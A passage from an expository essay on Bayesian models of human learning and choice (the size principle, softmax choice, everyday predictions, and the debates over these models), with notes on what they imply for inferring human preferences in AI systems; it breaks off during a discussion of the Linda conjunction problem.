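# Bayesian models of human learning and what they imply for learning human preferences

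## Bayes' rule as a theory of learning and choice

Bayesian models of cognition are mathematical accounts of how people learn from evidence. In these models, a learner starts with beliefs of differing strength and uses Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, to revise them as evidence comes in. Thomas Bayes wrote the rule down in the eighteenth century, and Pierre-Simon Laplace later rediscovered and developed it. Psychologists first compared people's judgements with the rule in the 1950s. Since about 2000 they have built Bayesian models of how people learn words, identify causes, predict everyday quantities and work out one another's goals.

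Working out what someone else wants is also an engineering problem. A developer who wants a computer system to act as its users would like has to infer their wishes from their behavior, such as which option they pick, how they rate an answer, or when they correct the system. This is called preference learning, and it can also use Bayes' rule. A choice is evidence about a preference only if the developer has some idea of how people choose, and the developer depends on psychology for that.

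### The parts of the rule

Most of what people learn goes beyond the evidence they have. Griffiths, Kemp and Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian models of cognition*, give the example of seeing an object's colour. The light that reaches the eye is a product of two unknowns, the colour of the surface and the colour of the lamp or sky above it. Recovering the surface colour is like solving y = a × b for a when only y is known. Deduction can't give the answer, so the best anyone can do is guess, using some prior idea of which surfaces and kinds of light are common.

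Bayes' rule makes such guessing exact. It has four parts. The hypothesis space is the set of possible explanations that the learner is able to consider. The prior is the probability the learner gives to each hypothesis before the new evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the observed evidence if a given hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence. For a hypothesis h and data d,

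P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / [sum of P(d | h′) × P(h′) over every hypothesis h′ in the space]

where the upright bar reads "given". The numerator is likelihood times prior. The denominator only rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Griffiths and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who coughs. They consider three explanations: a cold, lung cancer and stomach flu. The figures below are invented, but they follow the pattern of the example.

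| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of a cough | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.5600 | 96% |
| Lung cancer | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.0090 | 1.5% |
| Stomach flu | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.0145 | 2.5% |

Lung cancer is the most likely of the three to cause a cough, but it is the least probable explanation because it is so rare. Stomach flu is common but seldom causes a cough. A cold is the most probable explanation because it is both common and likely to cause a cough.

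In *A tutorial introduction to Bayesian models of cognitive development*, Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues describe belief as a fixed mass that the learner shifts among hypotheses, so whatever one hypothesis gains, the others lose. A hypothesis outside the space can therefore never gain any belief. For example, asthma isn't in the table, so a learner who uses it will never diagnose asthma, however long the patient coughs. As data accumulate, such a learner settles on the available hypothesis closest to the truth and may become very sure of it.

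Odds are easier to work with when there are only two hypotheses. The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 90% of the time. Someone picks one at random and flips it ten times. Ten heads are 357 times as probable with the biased coin as with the fair one, and since the prior odds were even, the posterior odds are 357 to 1 in favor of the biased coin. Five heads and five tails give odds of about 165 to 1 in favor of the fair coin.

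If the learner had instead started out thinking the biased coin a thousand times less likely, the same ten heads would leave odds of 357 to 1,000, or a probability of about 26%. Both learners are Bayesian, which means that their degrees of belief behave like probabilities and, after new evidence, are proportional to prior times likelihood. Their starting beliefs can be arbitrarily odd, so two Bayesian learners can see the same evidence and still disagree.

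### Rational analysis

To predict behavior from Bayes' rule, a researcher must specify the hypotheses, the priors and the goal. The psychologist John Anderson proposed a method, which he named rational analysis, for doing this without first guessing at mental mechanisms. *Is human cognition adaptive?* (Anderson, 1991) describes the method as deriving its predictions from the statistical structure of the environment and the assumption that people respond to it optimally.

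*Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition* (Chater and Oaksford, 1999) sets out Anderson's six steps. The theorist specifies the goal of the system, models the environment, makes minimal assumptions about computational limits, derives the best behaviour, compares it with data, and repeats the process to refine the theory.

Memory was an early application. Anderson explained forgetting as a result of efficient retrieval, not as the fault in storage that most people take it to be. He assumed that the goal of memory is to have information ready when it is likely to be useful, and that searching for each item has a cost. If p is the probability that a person needs an item, G the gain from retrieving it and C the cost of the search, the search should stop once pG falls below C. With a gain of 100 and a cost of 1, that happens when p is below 1%.

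The rest depends on how p changes over time. Anderson took an existing model of how often readers borrow library books and derived from it that p should fall as a power function of the time since last use, so that each doubling of the delay divides p by the same factor. Lael Schooler found that the chance of a *New York Times* headline mentioning Saddam Hussein also fell as a power function of the number of days since the last one that did. Human forgetting appears to follow a similar curve. In a more direct test, experimenters had people hold strings of digits in mind for between 1 and 16 seconds and varied how often they tested recall at each delay. The forgetting curves shifted towards the schedule of tests but did not fully match it.

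The fit is imperfect elsewhere too. Some critics suspect that the power curve is an artefact of averaging over people whose individual forgetting follows other curves. When Schooler varied both the delay and the presence of helpful cues, the delay mattered more, relative to the cues, than it would in an optimal memory.

Chater and Oaksford's other main example concerns reasoning, and it shows how much depends on the first two steps. In Peter Wason's selection task, people see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with an A has a 2 on its back. The logically correct choice is the A and the 7, the only cards that could break the rule. About 4% of people choose them. The most common choice, at 46%, is the A and the 2, and another 33% turn only the A. For decades psychologists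 cited this result as evidence that people reason badly.

Oaksford and Chater assumed a different goal, which was to find out whether the rule holds or whether letters and numbers are unrelated. They also assumed that people expect the things a rule mentions to be rare, as they usually are outside the laboratory. For example, someone testing the rule "if a saucepan falls, it clangs" learns something by going to look after hearing a clang from the next room. They could also look when they hear nothing, in case a pan has fallen silently, but they will almost always find no fallen pan. Under these assumptions the A card has the highest expected information, then the 2, then the 7, then the K. A person who turns two cards should therefore turn the A and the 2, as most people who choose two cards do. The analysis also predicted that choices would change if the experimenter made the properties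 common, and they did in later experiments.

So the same answers are mistakes on one account of what people are trying to do and sensible on another. This flexibility is both the attraction of rational analysis and its main weakness. Chater and Oaksford themselves ask whether many different rational analyses might fit any given set of data. They also worry that good solutions may not resemble the optimal one. In a problem such as finding the shortest route through many towns, several very good routes can look nothing like the best one. A theorist who expected behaviour to resemble the optimum would wrongly predict what someone who had found one of those routes would do.

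### What the mind computes, and how

The analysis of the card task does not imply that anyone calculates expected information while looking at the cards. The distinction between analyzing a task and describing how people carry it out comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who explained it in *Vision* (1982) using the example of a supermarket cash register.

The top level, the computational one, describes what the machine does and why. A cash register adds because shoppers expect certain things of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Only addition meets all these conditions. The second level covers the representation and the algorithm. A register might use Arabic numerals, start with the rightmost digits and carry when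 a sum exceeds nine, or it might work in binary. The third level is the hardware. A child adding on paper may use the same algorithm as the register with very different hardware.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm for how the brain combines the views from the two eyes, and later proposed a second. Experiments on human vision counted against the first and favoured the second, but the theory of what the brain was computing stayed the same. Marr still thought the top level was the most important. He compared studying only neurons to trying to understand how birds fly by studying feathers without any aerodynamics.

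Most Bayesian models of cognition belong to the top level. They specify which conclusion the evidence supports given certain priors, but not how a brain reaches it. Griffiths and colleagues accept that a Bayesian model can explain little about why a response takes 450 milliseconds, or why it takes longer when the stimulus moves to another part of the visual field. Perfors and colleagues argue that the models would remain useful even if brains could not do anything like Bayesian inference, because researchers could still compare people with the ideal.

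That is a reasonable position for a psychologist who wants to know what a mental ability is for, but it is less suited to predicting particular choices. Two algorithms can give the same answers in easy cases and different ones when time is short or the problem is large, and a purely computational theory doesn't specify where they will differ.

### A norm, a description and a tool

Some of the argument over Bayesian psychology comes from running together three uses of the same formula.

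One use of Bayes' rule is as a standard for how anyone ought to reason. Perfors and colleagues give two grounds for this. First, the laws of probability, including Bayes' rule, follow from a few consistency requirements on degrees of belief, such as that two valid routes to a conclusion must give it the same probability. Second, a reasoner who departs from the rule will predict less well in the long run than one who follows it. Neither argument establishes which priors are right or that the hypothesis space contains the truth.

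Bayes' rule can also be used to describe minds. The psychologist John Kruschke gives an example from vision in *Bayesian models of mind, psychometric models, and data analytic models* (2011). In a model of how people see hollows and bumps, the unknowns are the shape of the object and the direction of the light, and there is a strong prior that light comes from above. The model predicts that people will see whichever shape fits overhead lighting unless the evidence against it is strong. The priors and posteriors here are assumed to be in the viewer's head.

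The remaining use of Bayes' rule is as a statistician's tool. An analyst can use Bayesian methods to fit a line to ice cream sales and sleeve lengths without assuming that whatever produced the data reasons by Bayes' rule. Kruschke adds an in-between case, the psychometric model, in which the analyst uses data from a person to estimate something about that person's mind. For example, the analyst might use ratings of how alike various objects seem to map how the person represents them. The person need not be Bayesian for this to work. Kruschke is firmly in favour of Bayesian statistics but agnostic about whether minds are Bayesian.

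The dispute is mostly about how far Bayesian descriptions of how people think rely on Bayes' rule as a standard for how they should think. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) maintain that modellers rarely argue that people behave optimally, and that most use the models to explain what behaviour is for. Bowers and Davis (2012) reply that many researchers do appear to make claims about both optimality and how the mind computes. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, argues that the models cannot establish that people are rational by Bayes' standard, chiefly because the models rely on approximations. Kruschke had earlier objected, on related grounds, that if only a poor approximation to the Bayesian answer matches what people do, then people are not being Bayesian.

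On the question of whether people are rational, the critics seem to have the stronger argument. Their objection matters less when the models are used to predict behaviour, since a model can predict behaviour well without showing that the behaviour is ideal. Another difficulty is that very different behaviour can fit Bayes' rule, given different priors and likelihoods. Kruschke counts this as a strength, while others see it as a reason to doubt that the models can be tested.

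### Utility and the softmax choice rule

People's choices depend on their preferences as well as their beliefs. Someone who is certain that one cup holds tea and the other coffee has no reason to choose either cup over the other unless they prefer one of the drinks. Economists and psychologists represent preferences with a utility, a number for how much a person values an option. In machine learning, reward plays the same role.

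If people always took the option with the higher utility, one choice would reveal which of two things they preferred, and they would never change their minds. Real people order tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday. A choice model is an assumption about how a person's utilities lead to the choices we observe, and the usual ones give each option a probability. The most common is the softmax rule, which also goes by the names of the psychologist Duncan Luce and the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its utility times a number β:

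P(choose a) = exp(β × u(a)) / [sum of exp(β × u(b)) over every option b]

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. If two options have utilities 2 and 1, then at β = 0 both exponentials equal 1 and the person chooses each option 50% of the time. At β = 1 the exponentials are about 7.39 and 2.72, so the person chooses the better option 73% of the time. This rises to 95% at β = 3 and approaches 100% as β grows.

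With two options, the probability of choosing each depends only on β times the difference in their utilities. A person with a β of 3 who values tea one unit more than coffee will choose tea with the same probability as a person with a β of 1 who values it three units more. However many choices between the two drinks we observe, we cannot tell a mild preference in a reliable chooser from a strong preference in an erratic one.

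Like Marr's top level, the rule also doesn't specify a mechanism. It could describe a person who deliberately varies their choices, or one who always takes whatever looks best at the moment but whose sense of each option's value fluctuates randomly. If those fluctuations follow a Gumbel distribution, the second person's choices match the softmax formula exactly. The rule is popular well beyond psychology because it is convenient, and developers use its two-option form when they train language models on human comparisons.

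### From a choice back to a preference

An observer can use the rule in reverse to infer preferences from choices. Suppose a guest values either tea one unit more than coffee or coffee one unit more than tea, and the observer considers the two equally likely. The observer assumes softmax choice with β = 1 and then sees the guest pick tea.

Under the choice model, a tea-lover picks tea with probability 0.73 and a coffee-lover picks it with probability 0.27. The ratio of these likelihoods is about 2.7, so after one choice of tea, the posterior probability that the guest prefers tea is 73%. If the guest picks tea three times, the observer multiplies the odds by 2.7 three times, which gives about 20 to 1, or 95%. If one of the three choices had been coffee, it would have cancelled one of the tea choices, and the posterior probability would be 73% again.

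In this example, the observer uses Bayes' rule. The guest doesn't have to, because the calculation only assumes that they choose as the softmax rule describes. A statistician or a machine observing the guest would be using Bayes' rule as a tool, but if the observer is another person at the table, a psychologist might propose the same calculation as a description of that person's mind.

The 95% depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. Suppose the observer also allows that the guest might be indifferent, and gives all three hypotheses equal priors. After three cups of tea, the probability that the guest prefers tea is 73%, with 23% for indifference and 4% for a preference for coffee.

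The observer's conclusion depends just as much on the choice model. The table again uses two hypotheses, even odds and three cups of tea as evidence, and changes only the observer's model of how the guest chooses.

| How the observer thinks the guest chooses | Probability that the guest prefers tea |
|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 0 | 50% |
| Softmax, β = 0.5 | 82% |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 95% |
| Softmax, β = 3 | 99.99% |
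| Copies a tea-drinking host half the time, otherwise softmax with β = 1 | 72% |
| Always copies the tea-drinking host | 50% |

Every row includes a choice model, because Bayes' rule needs a likelihood and the choice model supplies it. Any theory of how people think, whether it concerns habit, politeness, poor memory or misjudged probabilities, therefore changes what their choices reveal about their preferences.

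A choice model is misspecified if it does not match how people choose, and more data may not correct the resulting errors. Suppose the guest always copies the host, but the observer assumes softmax with β = 1. After ten cups of tea, the observer is 99.995% sure that the guest prefers tea, although the choices carried no information about the guest's preference and the guest may dislike tea. The observer's calculation assumes that the guest does not copy, even if the observer never considered the possibility.

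## Guessing a rule from a few examples

The observer in the tea example weighed two or three hypotheses about a guest, but most learners have far more to choose from. When a parent points at a dalmatian and says "dog", the word could mean that one animal, all dalmatians, all dogs, or anything with four legs. Parents rarely say what a word doesn't apply to, yet children work out what most words mean from a handful of examples.

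In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum studied this problem with a number game. A computer program accepts some numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the others, following a rule hidden from the player. The player sees one or more numbers drawn at random from those the program accepts, then judges which others it would accept.

After seeing only 16, players are unsure about almost every other number. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they are nearly certain that the program accepts the other powers of two and rejects everything else. Logic alone doesn't justify this certainty, because the four examples also fit the rules "even numbers", "numbers below 80" and "powers of two except 4 and 32".

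### The size principle

Because the program draws its examples at random, the player can work out how probable they are under each hypothesis. Write |h| for how many numbers fit hypothesis h. If h is the rule, each of those numbers has a probability of 1/|h| of being the next example. For n examples drawn independently,

P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)^n

if all of them fit h, and zero if any of them does not. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. Among the hypotheses that fit the examples, smaller ones make the examples more probable, and their advantage multiplies with each new example.

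Six numbers in the range are powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and fifty are even. The first example, 16, has a probability of 1/6 under "powers of two" and 1/50 under "even numbers", so it favours powers of two by 8.3 to 1. The four examples together have probabilities of 1 in 1,296 and 1 in 6,250,000 under the same two rules. They favour powers of two by about 4,800 to 1, because four numbers drawn at random from the even numbers would very rarely all be powers of two.

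Now suppose the player starts out thinking "even numbers" ten times as probable, since it is the more familiar rule.

| Examples so far | Likelihood ratio in favour of powers of two | Posterior odds | Probability of powers of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 to 1 for even numbers | 9% |
| 16 | 8.3 | 1.2 to 1 for even numbers | 45% |
| 16, 8 | 69 | 6.9 to 1 for powers of two | 87% |
| 16, 8, 2 | 579 | 58 to 1 for powers of two | 98% |
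| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 4,823 | 482 to 1 for powers of two | 99.8% |

The conclusion changes at the second example. After the fourth, only a player who started with odds of more than 4,800 to 1 in favor of even numbers would still prefer them.

To judge a new number, the player adds up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that include it. With just these two hypotheses, the player is certain throughout that the program accepts 32, because both include it. The probability that the program accepts 10 falls from 55% after the first example to 0.2% after the fourth.

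The size principle needs a sensible prior, because on its own it can favor contrived rules. In the tutorial *Bayesian models of inductive learning*, Griffiths, Tenenbaum and Kemp use the examples 60, 80, 10 and 30. Ten numbers are multiples of 10, so that rule gives the examples a probability of 0.0001. The rule "multiples of 10 except 50 and 70" covers only eight numbers and gives the examples a probability of 0.00024, which is 2.4 times as high. Nobody guesses the second rule despite its higher likelihood, so people must give such contrived rules a very low prior or never consider them.

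The principle also depends on how the examples came about. If the player had picked 16 and asked the program about it, the answer "yes" would have had a probability of 1 under both rules, so it would have favoured neither. The same goes for evidence about preferences. Suppose a friend orders a vegetarian dish on three visits to a restaurant where ten of the fifty dishes are vegetarian. Someone who ate anything and picked at random would do this once in 125 times, so the orders are good evidence that the friend is a vegetarian. If the restaurant serves only vegetarian food, the same orders are no evidence of this, so an observer has to know the menu to interpret them.

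### How people play the game

Tenenbaum had eight people rate how likely each of 30 test numbers was to fit the rule. After seeing only the number 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with slightly higher ones for numbers that resembled 16, rating 8 above 9 and 17 above 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, their ratings were all close to 0 or 1. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, the ratings fell gradually with distance from the examples and dropped below 0.5 two or three steps beyond the highest and lowest.

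Psychologists had often attributed the all-or-nothing pattern to a mental system that finds rules, and the gradual pattern to another that judges similarity. Tenenbaum's model produces both patterns with one calculation. Its hypothesis space consists of 5,050 intervals, such as "16 to 23", and 33 sets of numbers with a mathematical property, such as the primes or the multiples of 7. Tenenbaum chose these two kinds because earlier studies had found that people group the digits 0 to 9 in both ways. The mathematical sets share half of the prior probability equally. The intervals share the other half, with more going to medium-sized ones, so an average mathematical set starts out about 150 times as probable as an average interval.

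When the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, "powers of two" contains far fewer numbers than its closest competitor, so it gets nearly all the posterior probability. When they are 16, 23, 19 and 20, the smallest interval that fits has eight numbers, but many others are only slightly larger. The interval from 15 to 24, for example, has ten, so the examples are only 2.4 times as probable under the smallest interval as under this one. The posterior therefore spreads over many overlapping intervals, and numbers further from the examples fall in fewer of them.

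The model's predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in people's average ratings. Tenenbaum also tested two simpler versions. One ignored the size of the hypotheses and treated all those that fitted the examples alike. It did well after one example, but its predictions did not become more specific after four, and it accounted for 74% of the variation. The other put all the probability on the smallest hypothesis that fitted the examples. It did well when there was a clear rule but generalized too little otherwise, and it accounted for 47%.

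A word-learning experiment gave similar results. People saw photographs with labels such as "Here is a blicket" and picked out other blickets from 24 objects. After one example, they chose objects based on how similar they were to it. After three, they quickly settled on the narrowest category that covered all the examples, so people who saw three dalmatians took "blicket" to mean dalmatian. The full model accounted for 98% of the variation in this experiment.

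The fits are close, but they are to the average judgements of small groups. Tenenbaum also chose the sets of examples and could adjust two numbers in the model: the share of the prior given to mathematical rules and the typical size of an interval.

### Predicting life spans and film takings

A researcher who models the number game has to guess the players' priors. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) instead chose questions for which public records could supply the prior. They asked 350 undergraduates to predict a total from a single partial figure, such as how much a film would earn if it had taken $10 million so far, how long an 18-year-old man would live, or how long a poem was if a friend had quoted line 5. Each student answered five such questions, and different students saw different partial figures.

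The model assumes that we are equally likely to come across something at any point in its course. If a man lives to 80, the probability of meeting him at any particular age is 1/80. This is the size principle again, with the total (here, 80 years) replacing the count of numbers that fit a rule. The prior is the distribution of totals in the records, which covered 5,302 films and 1,000 poems, among other things. The model predicts the median of the posterior, the value that the true total is equally likely to be above or below.

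The best way to predict turns out to depend on the shape of the prior.

| Shape of the prior | Examples | Best prediction of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Life spans, running times of films | Near the average at first, then a little above the current figure |
| Power law (mostly small values, a few enormous ones) | Film takings, lengths of poems | The current figure times a constant |
| Erlang (a hump near the low end and a thinning tail) | Terms in the US House of Representatives, reigns of pharaohs | The current figure plus a constant |

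The multiplying rule follows from a power-law prior, which makes the probability of a total T proportional to T^−γ, so a larger γ means that big totals are rarer. Multiplying by the likelihood, 1/T, and rescaling gives a posterior in which the probability that the total exceeds T is (t/T)^γ, where t is the current figure. Setting this to one half gives the median, T = 2^(1/γ) × t. For films, the best-fitting γ makes the multiplier about 1.5, so a film that has taken $40 million should finish near $60 million, and one that has taken $6 million near $9 million. Applied to human lifespans, the same multiplier would absurdly predict that a 10-year-old girl will die at 15 and a 75-year-old man at 112.

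The students' median answers followed the right shape in each case. Griffiths and Tenenbaum called the answers for life spans, running times, film takings, poems and terms in the House "indistinguishable" from the model's predictions, and the model had not been adjusted to fit them. The students even did well on cake baking times, which have an irregular distribution.

Participants overestimated the reigns of pharaohs. The correct rule for an Erlang prior is to add a constant to the years already reigned, and that constant is about 6.5 years based on historical records. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked another 35 students how long a typical pharaoh ruled, and the median answer was 30 years. A prior with that median gives a constant of about 12.4 years, which closely matched the first group's predictions. The participants in that group seem to have known roughly what kind of distribution to expect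 without knowing how short reigns were in ancient Egypt.

The researchers had no agreed distribution for time spent on hold to a box office, so they inferred the prior from the students' answers. A power law fitted best. It predicts the total wait by multiplying the time already waited by about 1.33, so someone who has waited three minutes should expect to wait about four in total. This is the same kind of inference as working out a guest's preference from the drinks they choose, and it has the same weakness, since it recovers the students' beliefs only if they predict in the way the model assumes.

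Each median summarises the answers of about 25 to 40 students, so the medians might match the Bayesian predictions even if no single student's answers do. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, built simple models in which each person remembers only a few instances and guesses from those. Asked how long a man of 61 will live, for example, one student might think of a grandfather who died at 68 and another of a neighbour who died at 90. Each guess is crude, but because different people remember different cases, the median of many guesses can be close to the Bayesian answer. Two remembered instances per person were enough to reproduce the group's accuracy. The spread of the students' answers also fitted this account better than one in which everybody knows the whole distribution.

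The reanalysis weakens the claim that individuals have accurate priors, but not the finding that the group's judgements are sensitive to the shape of the distribution. It also matters for preference learning, because developers often pool many people's judgements, and a model that describes the pooled judgements well may not describe any one person's. Other psychologists have since developed the idea of reasoning from a few instances into a general account of how people judge probabilities.

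### Do the models explain, or only fit?

Successes like these led to a long debate. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment*, argued that the models had too few constraints. They said modellers rarely measured the environment they claimed the mind had adapted to, made little use of evidence about mental processes, and seldom compared several Bayesian models of the same task. Bowers and Davis (2012) called many of the models "just-so stories", because a modeller can adjust priors, likelihoods and goals after seeing the data until the behaviour looks rational.

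*How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* (Marcus and Davis, 2013) argues that this charge also applies to the everyday predictions, even though their priors came from records. The model assumes that a friend's favourite line is equally likely to come from anywhere in a poem. In an online collection of favourite passages, most came from the beginning or end of a poem, with last lines about twice as common as first lines. The assumption also fails for films, which earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million in its first three days and $533 million in total, so nobody heard a running total of $10 million. With more realistic assumptions, the best predictions would be quite different, and the students' film estimates would be too high.

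Marcus and Davis also object to how Griffiths and Tenenbaum displayed the fit. Anyone who knows that a poem has a 67th line knows that it has at least 67 lines. If we plot only the number of lines remaining, the students' predictions match the model noticeably less closely.

The dubious assumption in the poem and film examples is in the likelihood, although Marcus and Davis present the examples as a problem with priors. That assumption is about how the student came to see the partial figure, just as the size principle is about how the player came to see the examples. The objection is strong against the claim that the predictions were optimal, but weaker against the claim that students reason roughly as the model describes, since they may never have thought about when box-office figures appear in the news.

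The assumed decision rule can matter just as much. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman showed people three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and had them bet on which one a speaker meant by "blue". In their model, the probability that a speaker chooses a word is proportional to how specific the word is. "Circle" fits one object and "blue" fits two, so someone who means the blue circle says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. "Blue" and "square" each fit two objects, so someone who means the blue square says "blue" half the time. If the speaker is equally likely to mean any of the objects, a listener who hears "blue" should put 60% on the blue square.

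If speakers always used the most specific word, nobody would call the blue circle "blue", so a listener who hears "blue" should put 100% on the blue square. Marcus and Davis show that this version fits people's bets much worse. They point out that the standard rule in decision theory is to always take the best option, and that Frank and Goodman could just as easily have adopted it. They also suspect that asking people to divide $100 among the words encouraged them to hedge.

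Frank and Goodman's rule is a case of the softmax rule, which psychologists had already used versions of for decades. It sets β = 1 and uses the logarithm of a word's specificity as the word's utility. The alternative is the same rule with a very large β. But Marcus and Davis are right that Bayes' rule does not favour either version, and the listener's conclusion about what the speaker wants depends heavily on which version describes the speaker.

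Marcus and Davis also object to the choice of tasks. One well-known Bayesian model assumes that people understand Newtonian physics and make mistakes only because they see positions imprecisely. It accurately predicts how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. When Marcus and Davis applied it to weights on a balance beam, which involves the same physics, it predicted that people would always answer correctly. But children and many adults often count the weights and ignore their distance from the middle. If researchers mostly publish results from tasks on which people do well, readers will think the models apply more widely than they do.

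Defenders of the models mostly denied holding the view under attack. In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011) replied that Bayesian fundamentalism does not exist, though Jones and Love's arguments would be a necessary corrective if it did. They said that Bayesian researchers study mental processes, attend to the environment and compare rival models. In their 2012 reply to Bowers and Davis, Griffiths and colleagues named the study of everyday predictions as one of the rare cases in which Bayesians had argued for optimal behaviour, and agreed that such an argument needs strong constraints. In *Relevant and Robust*, Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015) defended probabilistic models as one promising method among others for describing thought, but did not persuade Marcus and Davis.

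Tauber, Navarro, Perfors and Steyvers (2017) went further and dropped the claim of optimality. They treated priors and likelihoods as a theory of what people believe and estimated them from behaviour, rather than taking priors from the world and asking whether people match the ideal. In *Descriptive vs. optimal bayesian modeling* (2015), the psychologist Michael Frank welcomed their manuscript as an answer to the recurring criticism that models of an optimal mind can't be right when people so often reason badly.

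Estimating priors from behaviour seems the best way to resolve the dispute, and preference learning needs the same approach. However, a model with priors estimated this way will match that behaviour to some extent even if the model is wrong, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for it. Better evidence comes from fixing the model's settings and testing it on judgements that were not used to choose them.

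### Where the hypotheses come from

A model that passes this test may still not explain how the learner came up with the hypotheses. Tenenbaum wrote the list of 5,083 sets, and Jones and Love observe that such lists often contain strong but hidden psychological assumptions.

People's priors can come partly from earlier experience. Griffiths and colleagues compare someone who flips one coin 2,000 times with someone who flips each of 200 coins ten times. The first person learns a great deal about a single coin, while the second learns how much coins vary and so has a good prior for the next coin. A model can represent this with two levels of hypotheses, one about each coin and one about coins in general, and apply Bayes' rule to both. In the number game, the upper level could be about whether programs tend to use mathematical rules or intervals.

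Another approach replaces the list of rules with a small set of building blocks. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman had people sort coloured shapes to learn the meaning of an invented word, "wudsy". Their models build rules from features such as "blue" and logical terms such as "and", "not" and "for all", with a prior that favours shorter rules. Such a learner can reach a rule such as "the largest blue object in the set" without starting from a list that contains it.

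Both approaches begin with material the learner already understands. The philosophical paper *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) argues that a rule for changing the probabilities of claims cannot explain how someone came to understand those claims. For example, in a model that learns how much features vary within a category, the researcher has already specified the objects and features. Wu accepts that these models learn something real, and asks only that researchers state what the learner in each model started with.

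Like the learner who could never diagnose asthma, a system that infers preferences can't find a preference that its developer left off the list.

### Correcting the model with a neural network

Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, looked for what Tenenbaum's model of the number game did not capture. They used a much larger collection of human judgements, with yes-or-no answers about 255 sets of examples.

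They first used the Bayesian model to generate 100,000 artificial games, each with a rule drawn from the prior and random examples of it. They trained a neural network on these games until its answers almost matched those of the Bayesian model, with a correlation of 0.997. Then they trained the network further on people's answers to 178 of the sets, used another 26 to decide which version to keep, and tested it on the remaining 51. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the share of people who answered "yes", along with the typical size of the error (the root mean square, where 0 is perfect).

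| Model | Correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Tenenbaum's Bayesian model | 0.66 | 0.302 |
| The same, with every prior refitted to people's answers | 0.67 | 0.301 |
| The same, with priors and likelihoods refitted | 0.78 | 0.166 |
| Network trained only on people's answers | 0.54 | 0.221 |
| Hybrid: network trained on the Bayesian model, then on people's answers | 0.81 | 0.153 |

The original model does much worse here than in Tenenbaum's experiment, where its correlation with people's ratings was about 0.95. Participants gave different kinds of answer in the two studies, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but we would expect such a drop from Marcus and Davis's warning about hand-picked tasks.

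Lake and colleagues gave each of about 5,000 hypotheses its own adjustable prior, and the predictions on new sets hardly improved. This is evidence against the complaint that a modeller can fit anything by adjusting the priors. The predictions improved considerably when the researchers also dropped the assumption that every number that fits a rule is an equally likely example of it. That assumption produces the size principle, so the simple model seems to differ from people in its likelihood.

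When the examples are 66 and 78, for instance, the size principle favours "multiples of 6" over "even numbers" by about 10 to 1, because only sixteen numbers in the range are multiples of 6. The Bayesian model gives multiples of 6 a probability of 53% and even numbers 5%. People mostly overlooked the multiples of 6 or found them unconvincing, and even numbers had a weight of 46% in the hybrid's answers.

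For 8, 80 and 48, the Bayesian model assigns 89% probability to "multiples of 8", whereas people also took "even numbers" and "numbers ending in 8" seriously. They also accepted all the numbers in the eighties, which the hybrid did not predict. All three examples and every number in the eighties contain the digit 8, so people may have been using a rule missing from Tenenbaum's list.

The hybrid also beat its rivals in three other kinds of learning task, including the one about "wudsy" objects. In that task and in the number game, the additional training on human answers shifted the network towards simpler rules. The network had to train on artificial games first because there was far too little human data to set its 30 million adjustable numbers. Lake and colleagues do not suggest that children's minds develop through the same two steps. The training on human answers can also take the network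 away from Bayesian reasoning altogether.

The hybrid therefore predicts people better than the Bayesian model does, but it is harder to interpret as a theory of what people believe. Lake and colleagues partly address this by approximating the network's answers with a weighted mixture of the original rules. This can reveal that people favour even numbers more than the Bayesian model assumed, but it could miss a rule that was not in the original set.

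A network trained to copy people's behaviour also copies their mistakes. In another task, people learned invented commands that stood for sequences of coloured circles, and they answered about 81% of new commands correctly. In 24% of their wrong answers, they had matched each word to one circle. The same mistake made up 44% of the hybrid's errors, up from 10% before it was trained on human answers. The researchers could identify the wrong answers because they had written the rules. A developer who trains a network on people's choices usually has no rules to check those choices against. The network will learn to predict the choices people regret as well as the ones they stand by, and the accuracy of its predictions will not show the developer which are which.

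## Judging probabilities from a few mental samples

Some of the mistakes a network would copy from people follow a regular pattern. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told students about Linda, a woman who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then judged whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second.

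Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be more probable than the first. With T for bank teller and F for feminist,

P(T) = P(T and F) + P(T and not F)

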